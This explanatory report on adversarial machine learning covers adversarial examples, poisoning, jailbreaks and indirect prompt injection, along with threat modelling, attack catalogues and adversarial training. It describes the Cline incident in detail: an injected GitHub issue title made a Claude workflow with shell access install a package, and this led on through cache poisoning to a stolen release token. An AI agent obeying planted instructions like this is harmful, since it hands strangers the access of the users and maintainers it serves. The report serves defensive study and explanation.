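# Adversarial training and security collaboration against manipulated AI inputs

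## What is a manipulated input?

A manipulated input is data that someone has deliberately altered or written to make an AI system misbehave. The system may be a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories such as "harmless file" and "malware", or a language model, which reads and writes text. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. The field grew out of work on spam filters and malware detectors, whose makers have always faced active opponents, and it now covers photographs, speech, video, network traffic and text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted online between 2021 and July 2024.

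The best-known manipulated input is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes a more dangerous case, in which an attacker puts stickers or paint on a stop sign so that a self-driving car takes it for a "yield" sign. By altering either an image or the object a camera sees, an attacker can control the label and therefore what a system such as the car does next.

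Suppose that a language model manages someone's email. A model that acts through tools in this way, by sending messages or running code, is called an agent. The user asks it to summarise the week's messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains some ordinary text followed by a sentence telling the model to forward private correspondence to an outside address. If the model complies, the stranger gets the correspondence without breaking into the account. The attacker controlled only the wording of one email, which anyone can send, but gained the use of the user's own access. This example is invented, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists stealing private data and sending unauthorised emails among the aims of such attackers.

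### How researchers found adversarial examples

Spammers were altering inputs well before anyone tried it on image classifiers. They disguised the words that filters looked for and added words typical of legitimate mail. The timeline in a lecture by Goodfellow (2016) starts in 2004, with a paper on fooling spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently developed a general method for altering inputs. Both used the gradient, a calculation that shows how strongly raising each number in the input would push the model's output up or down. Developers use gradients to adjust a model during training, but the two groups kept the model fixed and used them to adjust the input.

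*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) approaches the problem from security. A classifier computes a score g(x) for an input x, and a positive score means "malicious". The attacker starts from a malicious sample x₀ and looks for the x with the lowest score within a set distance of x₀. A score just below zero would also evade detection, but the defender could then catch the sample by lowering the threshold slightly.

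Biggio and colleagues tried the method on detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file's structure. Removing keywords tends to break a PDF, so the attacker could only add them. Five to ten additions almost always got past a linear detector set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first, partly because their scores were so flat over large regions that the gradient gave the search no direction. The search could progress again once the researchers added a term that made the altered file more like legitimate ones.

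Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label of their choosing. With changes that a viewer could hardly see, they made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich".

This came as a surprise partly because image recognition had only just begun to work well. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* recalls that people had once been more surprised when object recognition succeeded than when it failed, and that this reversed once programs matched human scores on some tests. Researchers also assumed that a tiny change to a picture would not affect its label, because the object stays the same. Szegedy and colleagues showed on handwritten digits how badly that assumption could fail. A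 classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but deliberate changes roughly one-sixteenth as strong brought its accuracy to zero.

An altered image often also fooled networks other than the one it was made for, including networks trained on different examples. Among six digit classifiers, digits altered to fool one produced error rates from 2% to 87% on the others, including ordinary mistakes. Despite this variation, the altered images fooled other networks often enough that random quirks in each network could not explain it.

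Goodfellow and colleagues offered an account of why small changes do so much. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. If w stands for the weights and η for the attacker's change, then

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η.

Suppose no number may move by more than ε. The attacker raises the total most by moving every number by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n numbers and weights of average size m, the total then shifts by εmn. The limit ε is fixed, but n grows with the size of the picture. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. Shifting each by 1/255 of its range in the right direction moves the total as far as moving about 590 numbers of average weight from one end of the range to the other. Random noise raises the total about as often as it lowers it, so most of its effect cancels, which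 fits the result with the digits.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. An attack derived by treating the networks as linear needs little computation, and it did work on them. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that models rely on image features that do not match human perception.

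The classifiers in these experiments are now obsolete, but the weakness remains. Researchers have since exploited it in the physical world, with printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords), in which 100 of the 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain were adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing gradients. Nasr and colleagues regard attacks on language models as instances of the same problem that the field has studied for a decade.

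### Attacks on the running model and attacks on its training

The attacks described so far change a model's input but not the model itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters examples in the training data, so that the finished model is faulty from the start. Researchers demonstrated poisoning in 2006 against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 against spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, distinguishes evasion, which happens at test time, from poisoning, which happens at training time. In a backdoor attack, which involves both stages, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the deployed model to trigger the error.

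Poisoning calls for other defences, such as controlling where training data comes from. From here on, this report covers running models whose training data and weights the attacker cannot change.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who writes an input to make a language model do what its developer forbids, such as give out dangerous instructions. In a prompt injection, as in the email example, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. Many authors call this "indirect prompt injection" because the instructions reach the model through a document or a web page. Nasr and colleagues add that jailbreaks mostly concern content that is harmful to the public, while prompt injections harm particular users through their data and accounts.

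Who controls the input also determines what a defence has to achieve. The model can refuse a jailbreak because the request itself is harmful and nothing of value is lost by turning it down. Refusal is a poor response to a prompt injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether the agent carried out the attacker's task and whether it carried out the user's in each completed run. An email assistant that stops at the suspicious sentence avoids the attacker's task but leaves the user without a summary. Worse, anyone able to send an email could then disable the assistant at will. The model has to ignore the planted sentence and still use the honest text around it, sometimes in the same message.

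That is hard because nothing in the construction of a language model sets the planted sentence apart. The model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, and it processes them as a single sequence. At the start the sequence holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's request. Each time the agent acts, the surrounding software appends the action and whatever came back from it, such as an email or a web page. He and colleagues write the context at step t as

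Hₜ = (s, tᵤ, a₁…aₜ₋₁, o₁…oₜ₋₁),

where s is the system prompt, tᵤ the user's task, the a's are the agent's earlier actions and the o's are what the tools returned. The developer and the user wrote the first two items. The o's can come from anybody. Yet the model picks its next action on the basis of the whole sequence, and a planted instruction, once in, remains part of the context at every later step.

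Developers place markers between these parts, but the markers are also tokens, and a model treats them as boundaries only as far as it has been trained to. No rule in the software enforces them. A database, by contrast, can receive a command and its data separately, which is the usual defense against the attack known as SQL injection. Developers also can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users reasonably ask an assistant to follow the steps in a manual or deal with the requests in a colleague's email. Whether a sentence is an instruction to follow or just something to read depends on what the user wanted, which the sentence's wording alone may not reveal.

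### What the attacker sees, and how testers keep score

A threat model states what attackers want, what they know, what they can access and what resources they have. One part of it is how much of the model they can see. With white-box access, an attacker can see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and use them to compute gradients. With black-box access, an attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Some systems return a score for each possible answer, so an attacker can tell that a change is helping before the answer flips. Others return only the final label or text, which reveals less.

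Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than one might expect. An attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its weights, and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Biggio and colleagues tested this on the PDF detectors, using a substitute trained on just 100 files labelled by querying the target. The attacks succeeded only slightly less often than with perfect knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

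White-box access is a smaller advantage against language models because text changes in discrete steps, a word at a time, and a small change of wording can have large and unpredictable effects. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based attacks on these models unreliable and generally recommended methods that work on the text directly. Defenders still test under white-box conditions because a defence that holds against the best-informed attacker should also hold against less-informed ones.

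The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met. This figure means little without the number of tries allowed. If an attacker can send 100 variants of an injected email, and each has an independent 3% chance of working, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one variant may well resist similar ones, and an attacker who learns from failures may improve on the 3%.

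A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing every request, but this makes it useless. Testers therefore report both the attack success rate and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the model completes. They measure utility on clean inputs to see how much the defence reduces normal performance, and again during attacks to see whether the model still completes the user's task. The PDF experiments dealt with the same problem by fixing the rate of false alarms before counting the malicious files that went undetected.

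Someone has to carry out the attacks to obtain such figures. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers may write their attacks by hand or train another model to generate them. Security specialists call it purple-teaming when the developer then uses each attack found to strengthen the system, for instance by training the model on it, because this combines the work of attackers (red) and defenders (blue).

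## How do security experts and machine-learning researchers anticipate attacks?

Red-teamers can try only a small fraction of the possible attacks, so a team must first decide which ones matter. Security engineers do this by threat modelling. They work out on paper how someone could attack a system, preferably before anyone builds it, and then judge each defence against that model. Machine-learning researchers also write threat models, usually in a page near the start of a paper. The two groups tend to notice different dangers, and in February 2026 an attack on a coding tool called Cline exploited a gap between them.

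### Writing a threat model

Security experts and machine-learning researchers start by identifying what is worth protecting. For the email assistant described earlier, this is the private correspondence and the ability to send messages in the user's name. An attacker may have little interest in the model itself.

The team then diagrams how data moves through the system and marks each place where material from outsiders enters. Some of these places are easy to miss. A stranger can write an email's body, subject line, displayed sender name, attachments and perhaps a calendar invitation, and the assistant may read all of them. A trust boundary is the line between material the engineers control and material they don't. Anything that crosses it must either be checked or be sent somewhere it can do no harm.

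The rest of the threat model describes the attacker. He and colleagues give a fairly complete description for agents. Their attacker wants the agent to carry out a task the attacker has chosen, and knows the agent's architecture, its input format and how the defence works. The attacker can add text to what the tools return, but can't alter the system prompt, the user's request, the weights or the agent's computing environment. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, assume a somewhat different attacker, who even knows the user's exact request and the legitimate data around the injection. They admit that this is generous, since a real attacker often can't see what an unknown victim has asked for.

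People anticipating attacks can easily overlook how many attempts an attacker can make, although this number can decide the outcome. The strongest attacks that He and colleagues tested can take hundreds of runs per task, and Chen and colleagues allowed 800 attempts per task in one test. Sending 800 emails to one person would probably attract attention, but an attacker could avoid this by rehearsing on a copy of the same assistant and sending only the email that worked.

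Both papers assume that the attacker knows the defence. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. They follow it for a practical reason: many people know a system's design, including former employees, and replacing a leaked design takes a long time, while replacing a key takes minutes.

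The principle is harder to apply to a trained model because it has no obvious key. Many companies keep their weights secret, but replacing them means training again, and attacks that transfer from a substitute model work without them. Chen and colleagues leave attackers who can see the weights out of their main threat model, though they test two white-box attacks separately. They argue that gradient-based attacks on language models produce unreadable strings, which a simple filter can catch. They may be right, but the model's safety then depends on a filter that, by the same principle, the attacker should be assumed to know about.

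### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that had recently reached five million installations. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line program. The Hacker News (2026) classed this as a supply chain attack, which reaches people through software they already trust. Rizwan (2026) gave Cline's own account in *Post-mortem* a week later.

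Cline's source code is on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop software. Anyone with an account can post a public note there, called an issue, usually to report a bug. GitHub runs automated jobs, called workflows, on its own machines. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each new issue and made a first response. They let any GitHub user trigger the workflow and gave Claude a shell, a tool for running arbitrary commands on the machine.

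A threat model of this workflow would have started with the release tokens, the passwords that Cline used to publish new versions. Anyone who held them could run code on the computers of every developer who installed updates automatically. The workflow pasted the issue's title, which was untrusted input, straight into Claude's instructions. Kerckhoffs's assumption held here because the workflow file was public, including the model's name, the wording of the prompt and the list of tools. The attacker could control only the text of an issue, which required just a free account.

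Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness in late December. In *Clinejection* (2026), he describes testing the attack on a copy of Cline's repository. He wrote an issue title in which an instruction to install a package was disguised as an error message. Claude followed the instruction in every attempt, and the package could run any code its author chose during installation.

The machine that ran this workflow did not hold the release tokens. According to Rizwan, the workflow could only read the code and write to issues. However, it shared a GitHub cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time, with the workflow that built Cline's nightly test version. A workflow can't overwrite an existing cache entry, but once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused for longest.

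An attacker who controlled the issue workflow could therefore fill the cache with junk, wait for the legitimate entries to be deleted and replace them with altered files. The nightly workflow would load and run those files at about 02:00 UTC, giving them access to the release tokens, which could also publish Cline's regular versions. Khan adds that GitHub had made this attack much easier a month before Cline added its workflow. Until 20 November 2025, GitHub had cleared excess entries only once a day.

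Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. Nobody dealt with the report until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. Staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. They thought they had finished because the management page they checked afterwards listed no active tokens. The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and he forwarded it to Cline. The company replied that it had revoked everything.

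A week later someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0, which was the latest version for about eight hours. The program itself was unchanged from the previous release, and the only significant addition was a command that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer.

How the token leaked is less certain. Chen and colleagues cite the case as an actual hijacking, but Rizwan wrote only that an attacker *could* have used an issue title in this way. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides evidence that someone did. Michael Bargury, who co-founded a company that sells security for agents, investigated with his own AI agent. He recovered a deleted issue of 28 January from an archive of GitHub activity. Its title carried an injection copied from a test repository that Khan had left public. The account that opened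 the issue had a name resembling that of GitHub's own automation, and closed the issue within five minutes. Khan saw signs of a poisoned cache in Cline's nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February.

The dates fit, and Bargury attributes the theft to this account with high confidence. But the scripts that the title led to were gone by the time he looked, so the theft of the token is still an inference, though a strong one. He thinks the culprit was probably a bug hunter making a demonstration, because the unauthorised release did no damage.

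### What each field would have noticed

A machine-learning researcher would have flagged how Cline's workflow handled the issue title. The training method in *SecPO* teaches a model to ignore instructions in a separate slot for outsiders' text, and it relies on the surrounding software to put that text there. Cline's workflow put the title among the trusted instructions, so even a model trained this way would have had little reason to ignore it.

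Most of the other links in the attack chain are security engineering problems: the issue workflow's shell access, the shared cache, the nightly tokens that could publish regular versions, the unanswered report and the token that remained active. Khan's proposed remedies all address problems of this kind. He advised Cline to remove shell access from the issue workflow, stop using the cache in workflows that handle release tokens, and publish nightly versions under separate names with separate credentials.

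Yet a security engineer or a machine-learning researcher working alone might have approved the workflow. An engineer who checked its permissions would have found that it could read public code and write comments. A researcher would have seen that strangers could fool the model, but that they would apparently gain little by doing so. To see the danger, someone has to assume that the model will run a stranger's command, then ask what else the machine running that command can reach. Rizwan later concluded that the arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

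Research papers on prompt injection have a similar gap. He and colleagues assume that the attack ends with the injected task and that the attacker cannot alter the computing environment. At Cline, the injected task was only the first step, and the next was to change the environment of a different workflow. The assumption is reasonable in a paper about training models, but it means that a low attack success rate in such a paper does not indicate how much harm the remaining successful attacks could do.

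### Shared catalogues of attacks

Shared catalogues of attacks give security experts and machine-learning researchers a common vocabulary and save each team from compiling its own list. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, already ran ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods used to attack ordinary computer networks. In October 2020, it published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with Microsoft and other companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. The matrix became MITRE ATLAS the following year. Each column covers one of the attacker's aims, in rough order from scouting the target to doing damage, and lists known techniques for achieving it. Case studies show which of these techniques were used in real incidents and research demonstrations. Security teams can use the matrix to chart an attack on an AI system much as they would chart a network break-in.

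NIST's AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, is closer to the research literature. It sorts attacks by stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also reviews known mitigations and their limits. That makes it more useful for stating a threat model precisely than for retracing an incident.

The third catalogue comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its list of the ten worst risks in web applications. It has kept a similar list for applications built on language models since 2023, and OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with the August 2026 edition. According to SC Media, prompt injection is first in the new edition and the disclosure of sensitive information is second. Third is "excessive agency", which means that an agent has more tools, permissions or independence than its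 job requires. Supply chain risks and poisoned data come next.

For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP compared the experts' ranking with thousands of recorded incidents. The experts put prompt injection first, but it would not have made the list on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP argues that few clean cases reach a public database because teams work hard to stop injections. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if attackers had so far found easier methods. The experts' ranking matched the incident records much more closely on the disclosure of sensitive information.

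In a design review, a team can check each trust boundary in its data-flow diagram against a catalogue. For every entry that applies, it records either a countermeasure or a reason for accepting the risk. The 2026 OWASP list cross-references ATLAS and NIST, so a team that starts from one catalogue can look for tests or fixes in the others.

Only editions from before 21 December 2025 can show whether the catalogues described the attack on Cline in advance, so the 2026 list doesn't count. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the previous edition, lists indirect prompt injection as a common trigger of harm and excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy as the usual root causes. This description fits a bug-sorting agent with shell access rather well. OWASP's example, however, was an assistant that needs to read a mailbox but can also send mail from it.

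OWASP had also published a separate list for agents less than two weeks before Cline added its workflow. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a summary by FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists goal hijacking, supply chain vulnerabilities and unexpected code execution among the categories. All three played a part at Cline. ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy also had entries for indirect prompt injection and supply chain attacks.

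So the catalogues had included the main steps of the attack, but the whole path, from a public bug report through a shared cache to a release token, is too specific for a list of ten broad categories. More specific warnings existed elsewhere. Khan notes that the company Aikido Security had publicly described the same faulty configuration, and that his own tool for poisoning GitHub caches was freely available.

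Cline's maintainers could have blocked the attack path without foreseeing it. Anyone who took the entry on excessive agency seriously would have asked why an agent that sorts bug reports needs a shell. Removing the shell would have broken the attack chain, even if nobody on the team knew how GitHub's cache works. But people soon learn to ignore warnings they see everywhere, and this entry applies to almost every coding agent.

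### What people plant on the open web

Catalogues of possible attacks give little idea of how often people attempt them. Attempts are easiest to look for on the public web. In April 2026, Google published a study of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, used Google's Gemini model to classify each match by intent, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless text from articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

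Many of the real injections were pranks. Others gave AI systems advice on summarising the page, promoted the site's own business or tried to turn automated visitors away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finished loading. A small number were designed to steal data, and some contained commands that would delete the user's files. Google considered these malicious injections crude and thought the destructive ones unlikely to work. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or a few thousand.

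For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched some 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the same archive. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts, or roughly one in 87,000.

Most of the people who planted these texts were not attackers in the usual sense. Site operators themselves wrote four-fifths of the injections and put more than half of those in HTTP headers, technical lines that a server sends with a page but readers never see. Visitors' comments contained 220, or just under 2%. Across this archive and two other sources, about 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 to manipulate somebody's reputation.

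Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed web pages containing injections, and the injections seldom worked. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of cases when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from the main text.

Both studies began by searching for known phrases, so they would have missed an attacker who avoided those phrases. A web archive also contains no private email and few short-lived pages. The issue that Bargury recovered was open for less than five minutes, and a monthly snapshot would almost certainly have missed it. These figures are good evidence about people who leave notes for any bot that visits, but poor evidence about attackers who pick a specific target.

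### Average accuracy and the worst case

Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on examples that represent what it will meet in use. If p(x) is the probability that input x occurs and e(x) the probability that the model gets it wrong, they want a low average error:

Σ p(x) · e(x).

An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. If S is the set of inputs that the threat model lets the attacker produce, a security engineer cares about the worst of them:

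max e(x), for x in S.

A low average error puts no useful limit on the worst case, because inputs that rarely occur by chance barely affect the average. A filter that catches 9,900 of 10,000 injected emails in a test scores 99%, but an attacker who finds one of the 100 that got through can send it to everyone, and the filter may stop none of those copies.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" as security. That judgment fits attacks that steal private data, where one success may expose everything, but it is too harsh where each failure does little harm. For example, people still value spam filters even though some spam gets through every day.

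The web study and the Cline case show how much the two measures can differ. Khodayari and colleagues tested texts that strangers had left on the web, and no model followed them more than 8% of the time. Khan wrote one title for one agent, whose instructions and tools he could read, and it succeeded every time. The models and tasks also differed, so tailoring alone may not explain the gap. But a developer who had seen only the web study would have badly underestimated the risk from someone like Khan.

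### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Both fields agree that a serious test needs adaptive attackers, but they don't always mean the same thing by "adaptive". He and colleagues point out that machine-learning papers have used the word for attackers who know about the defence, while security specialists use it for attackers who refine their attack by interacting with the target repeatedly. He and colleagues call the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive".

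Someone who studies a published defence, designs an attack against it and submits that attack once is adaptive only in the machine-learning sense. Some automated red-teaming tools are adaptive only in the security sense, because they keep rewriting an injection in response to what the agent does without knowing anything about the defence. A defence might withstand either kind of attacker but fail against one who knows how it works and can keep revising the attack. Any claim that a defence withstands adaptive attacks should therefore state what the attackers knew and how many tries they had. From here on, an adaptive attacker is someone who knows the defence and designs the attack against it, usually refining the attack over many tries.

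### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use and make their systems resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems behave.

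Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article also calls adversarial examples. The article does not mention prompt injection, though the wording seems broad enough to include it. It also does not set a maximum attack success rate or a number of tries that a system must withstand, and leaves such detail to technical standards.

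Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Sorting bug reports is not a listed use, so Article 15 would not have covered Cline's workflow even if it had already applied.

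## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training adds a step to ordinary training. Before each update of the model's weights, the developer alters inputs to fool the model in its current state, then trains it on those inputs with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried training on altered images in 2013, but according to Goodfellow and colleagues, finding each image took so much computation that it was hard to experiment. Researchers developed today's method mostly between 2014 and 2020, on image classifiers that are now obsolete, but the method is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains image classifiers towards the same objective, using a variant from 2019 that needs less computation.

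### A linear classifier

In a simple example, a linear classifier sorts small colour photographs into cats and dogs. Each photograph is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1. The classifier adds a constant b to the weighted sum of these numbers and labels the photograph "cat" if the total is positive. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

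To make the classifier label a cat as a dog, the attacker changes every number by the full 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. A cat image that scored 0.9 now scores about −0.06, so the classifier labels it a dog.

Real weights differ in size. If the limit is ε, the attacker can shift the score by at most ε|wᵢ| through the i-th number, so the worst total shift is

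ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is shorthand for the sum of the absolute weights. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The margin m = y(w · x + b) is positive when the classifier is right, and no allowed change can flip a correct answer whose margin is larger than ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the ordinary digits wrong, but 99% of the altered ones when ε was a quarter of the range.

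Ordinary training lowers a loss, which is a number that is high when the model is wrong and close to zero when it is right by a wide margin. For this kind of classifier, a common choice is log(1 + exp(−m)). Goodfellow and colleagues subtracted the worst shift from the margin inside the loss, which gives

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

To make this small, training has to push the margin above the worst shift, not just above zero. The weights have to change relative to each other, because doubling b and all the weights would double both the margin and the worst shift, leaving a vulnerable photograph vulnerable. Roughly, a number whose average differs between cats and dogs by less than 2ε adds more to the worst shift than to the typical margin, so training tends to shrink its weight. The classifier comes to rely on the larger differences between the two animals.

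The extra term resembles a standard penalty that developers add to the loss to keep weights small. But the extra term is inside the loss and stops mattering once the margins are wide enough, while the standard penalty applies however wide they are. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits, even a penalty of 0.0025 per unit of weight in the first layer was too strong and left the network with an error rate above 5% on its training data. Adversarial training with ε at 0.25 worked well on the same task.

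### The general objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal for any model:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. The attacker's change is δ, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss on the altered input. The inner "max over δ in S" finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for one input. E averages that worst loss over the data, and the outer "min over θ" chooses the weights that minimize this average. The objective therefore combines the worst case used in security engineering with the average used in machine learning. Because it averages over inputs, a model can score well on it and still fail on a few photographs.

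S is the threat model in mathematical form. For images, researchers usually let it contain every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε. If the worst loss for a photograph is low enough, no change in S can fool the model on that photograph. This guarantee does not cover changes outside S. A sticker on a stop sign alters a few pixels by more than ε, so it falls outside this S even though a person would still read the sign correctly.

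S can also be too large. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. Mądry and colleagues point out that an earlier paper nevertheless reported 70% accuracy with ε at 0.7. That paper's tests used only a weak attack, which missed the grey square. Finding the true inner maximum requires a thorough search.

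### Searching for the worst change

A formula gives the worst change for the linear classifier. Neural networks have no such formula, and exact calculation is practical only for very small ones. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) calculated the worst change exactly for two small networks that read handwritten digits, but only with ε at 0.1. At 0.3, the calculation was too large. Developers therefore use an approximate search during training.

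The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which they call the fast gradient sign method, treats the network as if it were linear:

1. Run the input through the model and compute the loss (a forward pass).
2. Work backwards through the model to find the gradient of the loss with respect to each number in the input (a backward pass).
3. Move each number by the full ε, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

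In symbols, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), where ∇ₓL is the gradient. On a linear classifier, this finds the worst change exactly. In a neural network, the gradient describes the loss only close to x, so the loss may stop rising or begin to fall well before the end of a full-sized step.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each one:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed range around the input.
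2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current, already altered input.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any number is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 until k steps are complete.

Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, they set ε to 8, α to 2 and k to 7. Seven steps of 2 can move a pixel value by 14, most of the way across its allowed range.

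PGD could still get stuck on a damaging change when a much worse one exists elsewhere in S. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images. The searches ended at many different changes, but for each image the losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The experiment is good evidence for this, though they acknowledge that it can't rule out a few isolated, far more damaging changes that gradients don't lead to.

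Training on random changes takes much less computation than searching for adversarial ones, but it hardly helps, because the effects of random noise mostly cancel and the altered examples are often no harder than the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two on handwritten digits. Without any special training, a network got 89.4% of one-step adversarial examples wrong. Adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%, but training with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

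### Keeping the attack up to date

After finding the altered input x + δ, the developer holds δ fixed and updates the weights as in ordinary training. The worst δ depends on the weights, but Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies holding it fixed under certain conditions. If δ is the worst change for the current weights, a small enough update that lowers the loss on x + δ also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neural network training meets neither condition. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training.

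The argument covers only one update, since the next set of weights has a different worst change. Suppose an update turns one of the cat classifier's weights from positive to negative. Lowering the input number that weight multiplies used to make a cat look more like a dog, but now it makes the cat look less like one. If the developer had computed a set of altered photographs in advance, the classifier could learn to handle them all while its worst shift stayed as large as before. The developer therefore has to run the attack inside the training loop, against the current weights.

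In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial examples computed against the current network. They also varied ε at random from image to image, because networks that always trained with the same ε became robust only to changes of that size.

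### Models that only looked robust

Kurakin and colleagues trained their network against a one-step attack that pushed each image towards the label the network ranked lowest. When they tested the network with the same attack, changing pixel values by up to 16 out of 255, it labelled 73.9% of the images correctly, close to its 77.6% on clean images. An ordinary network scored 29.5% under the same attack. Training gave almost no protection against an attack with many small steps, which reduced the trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

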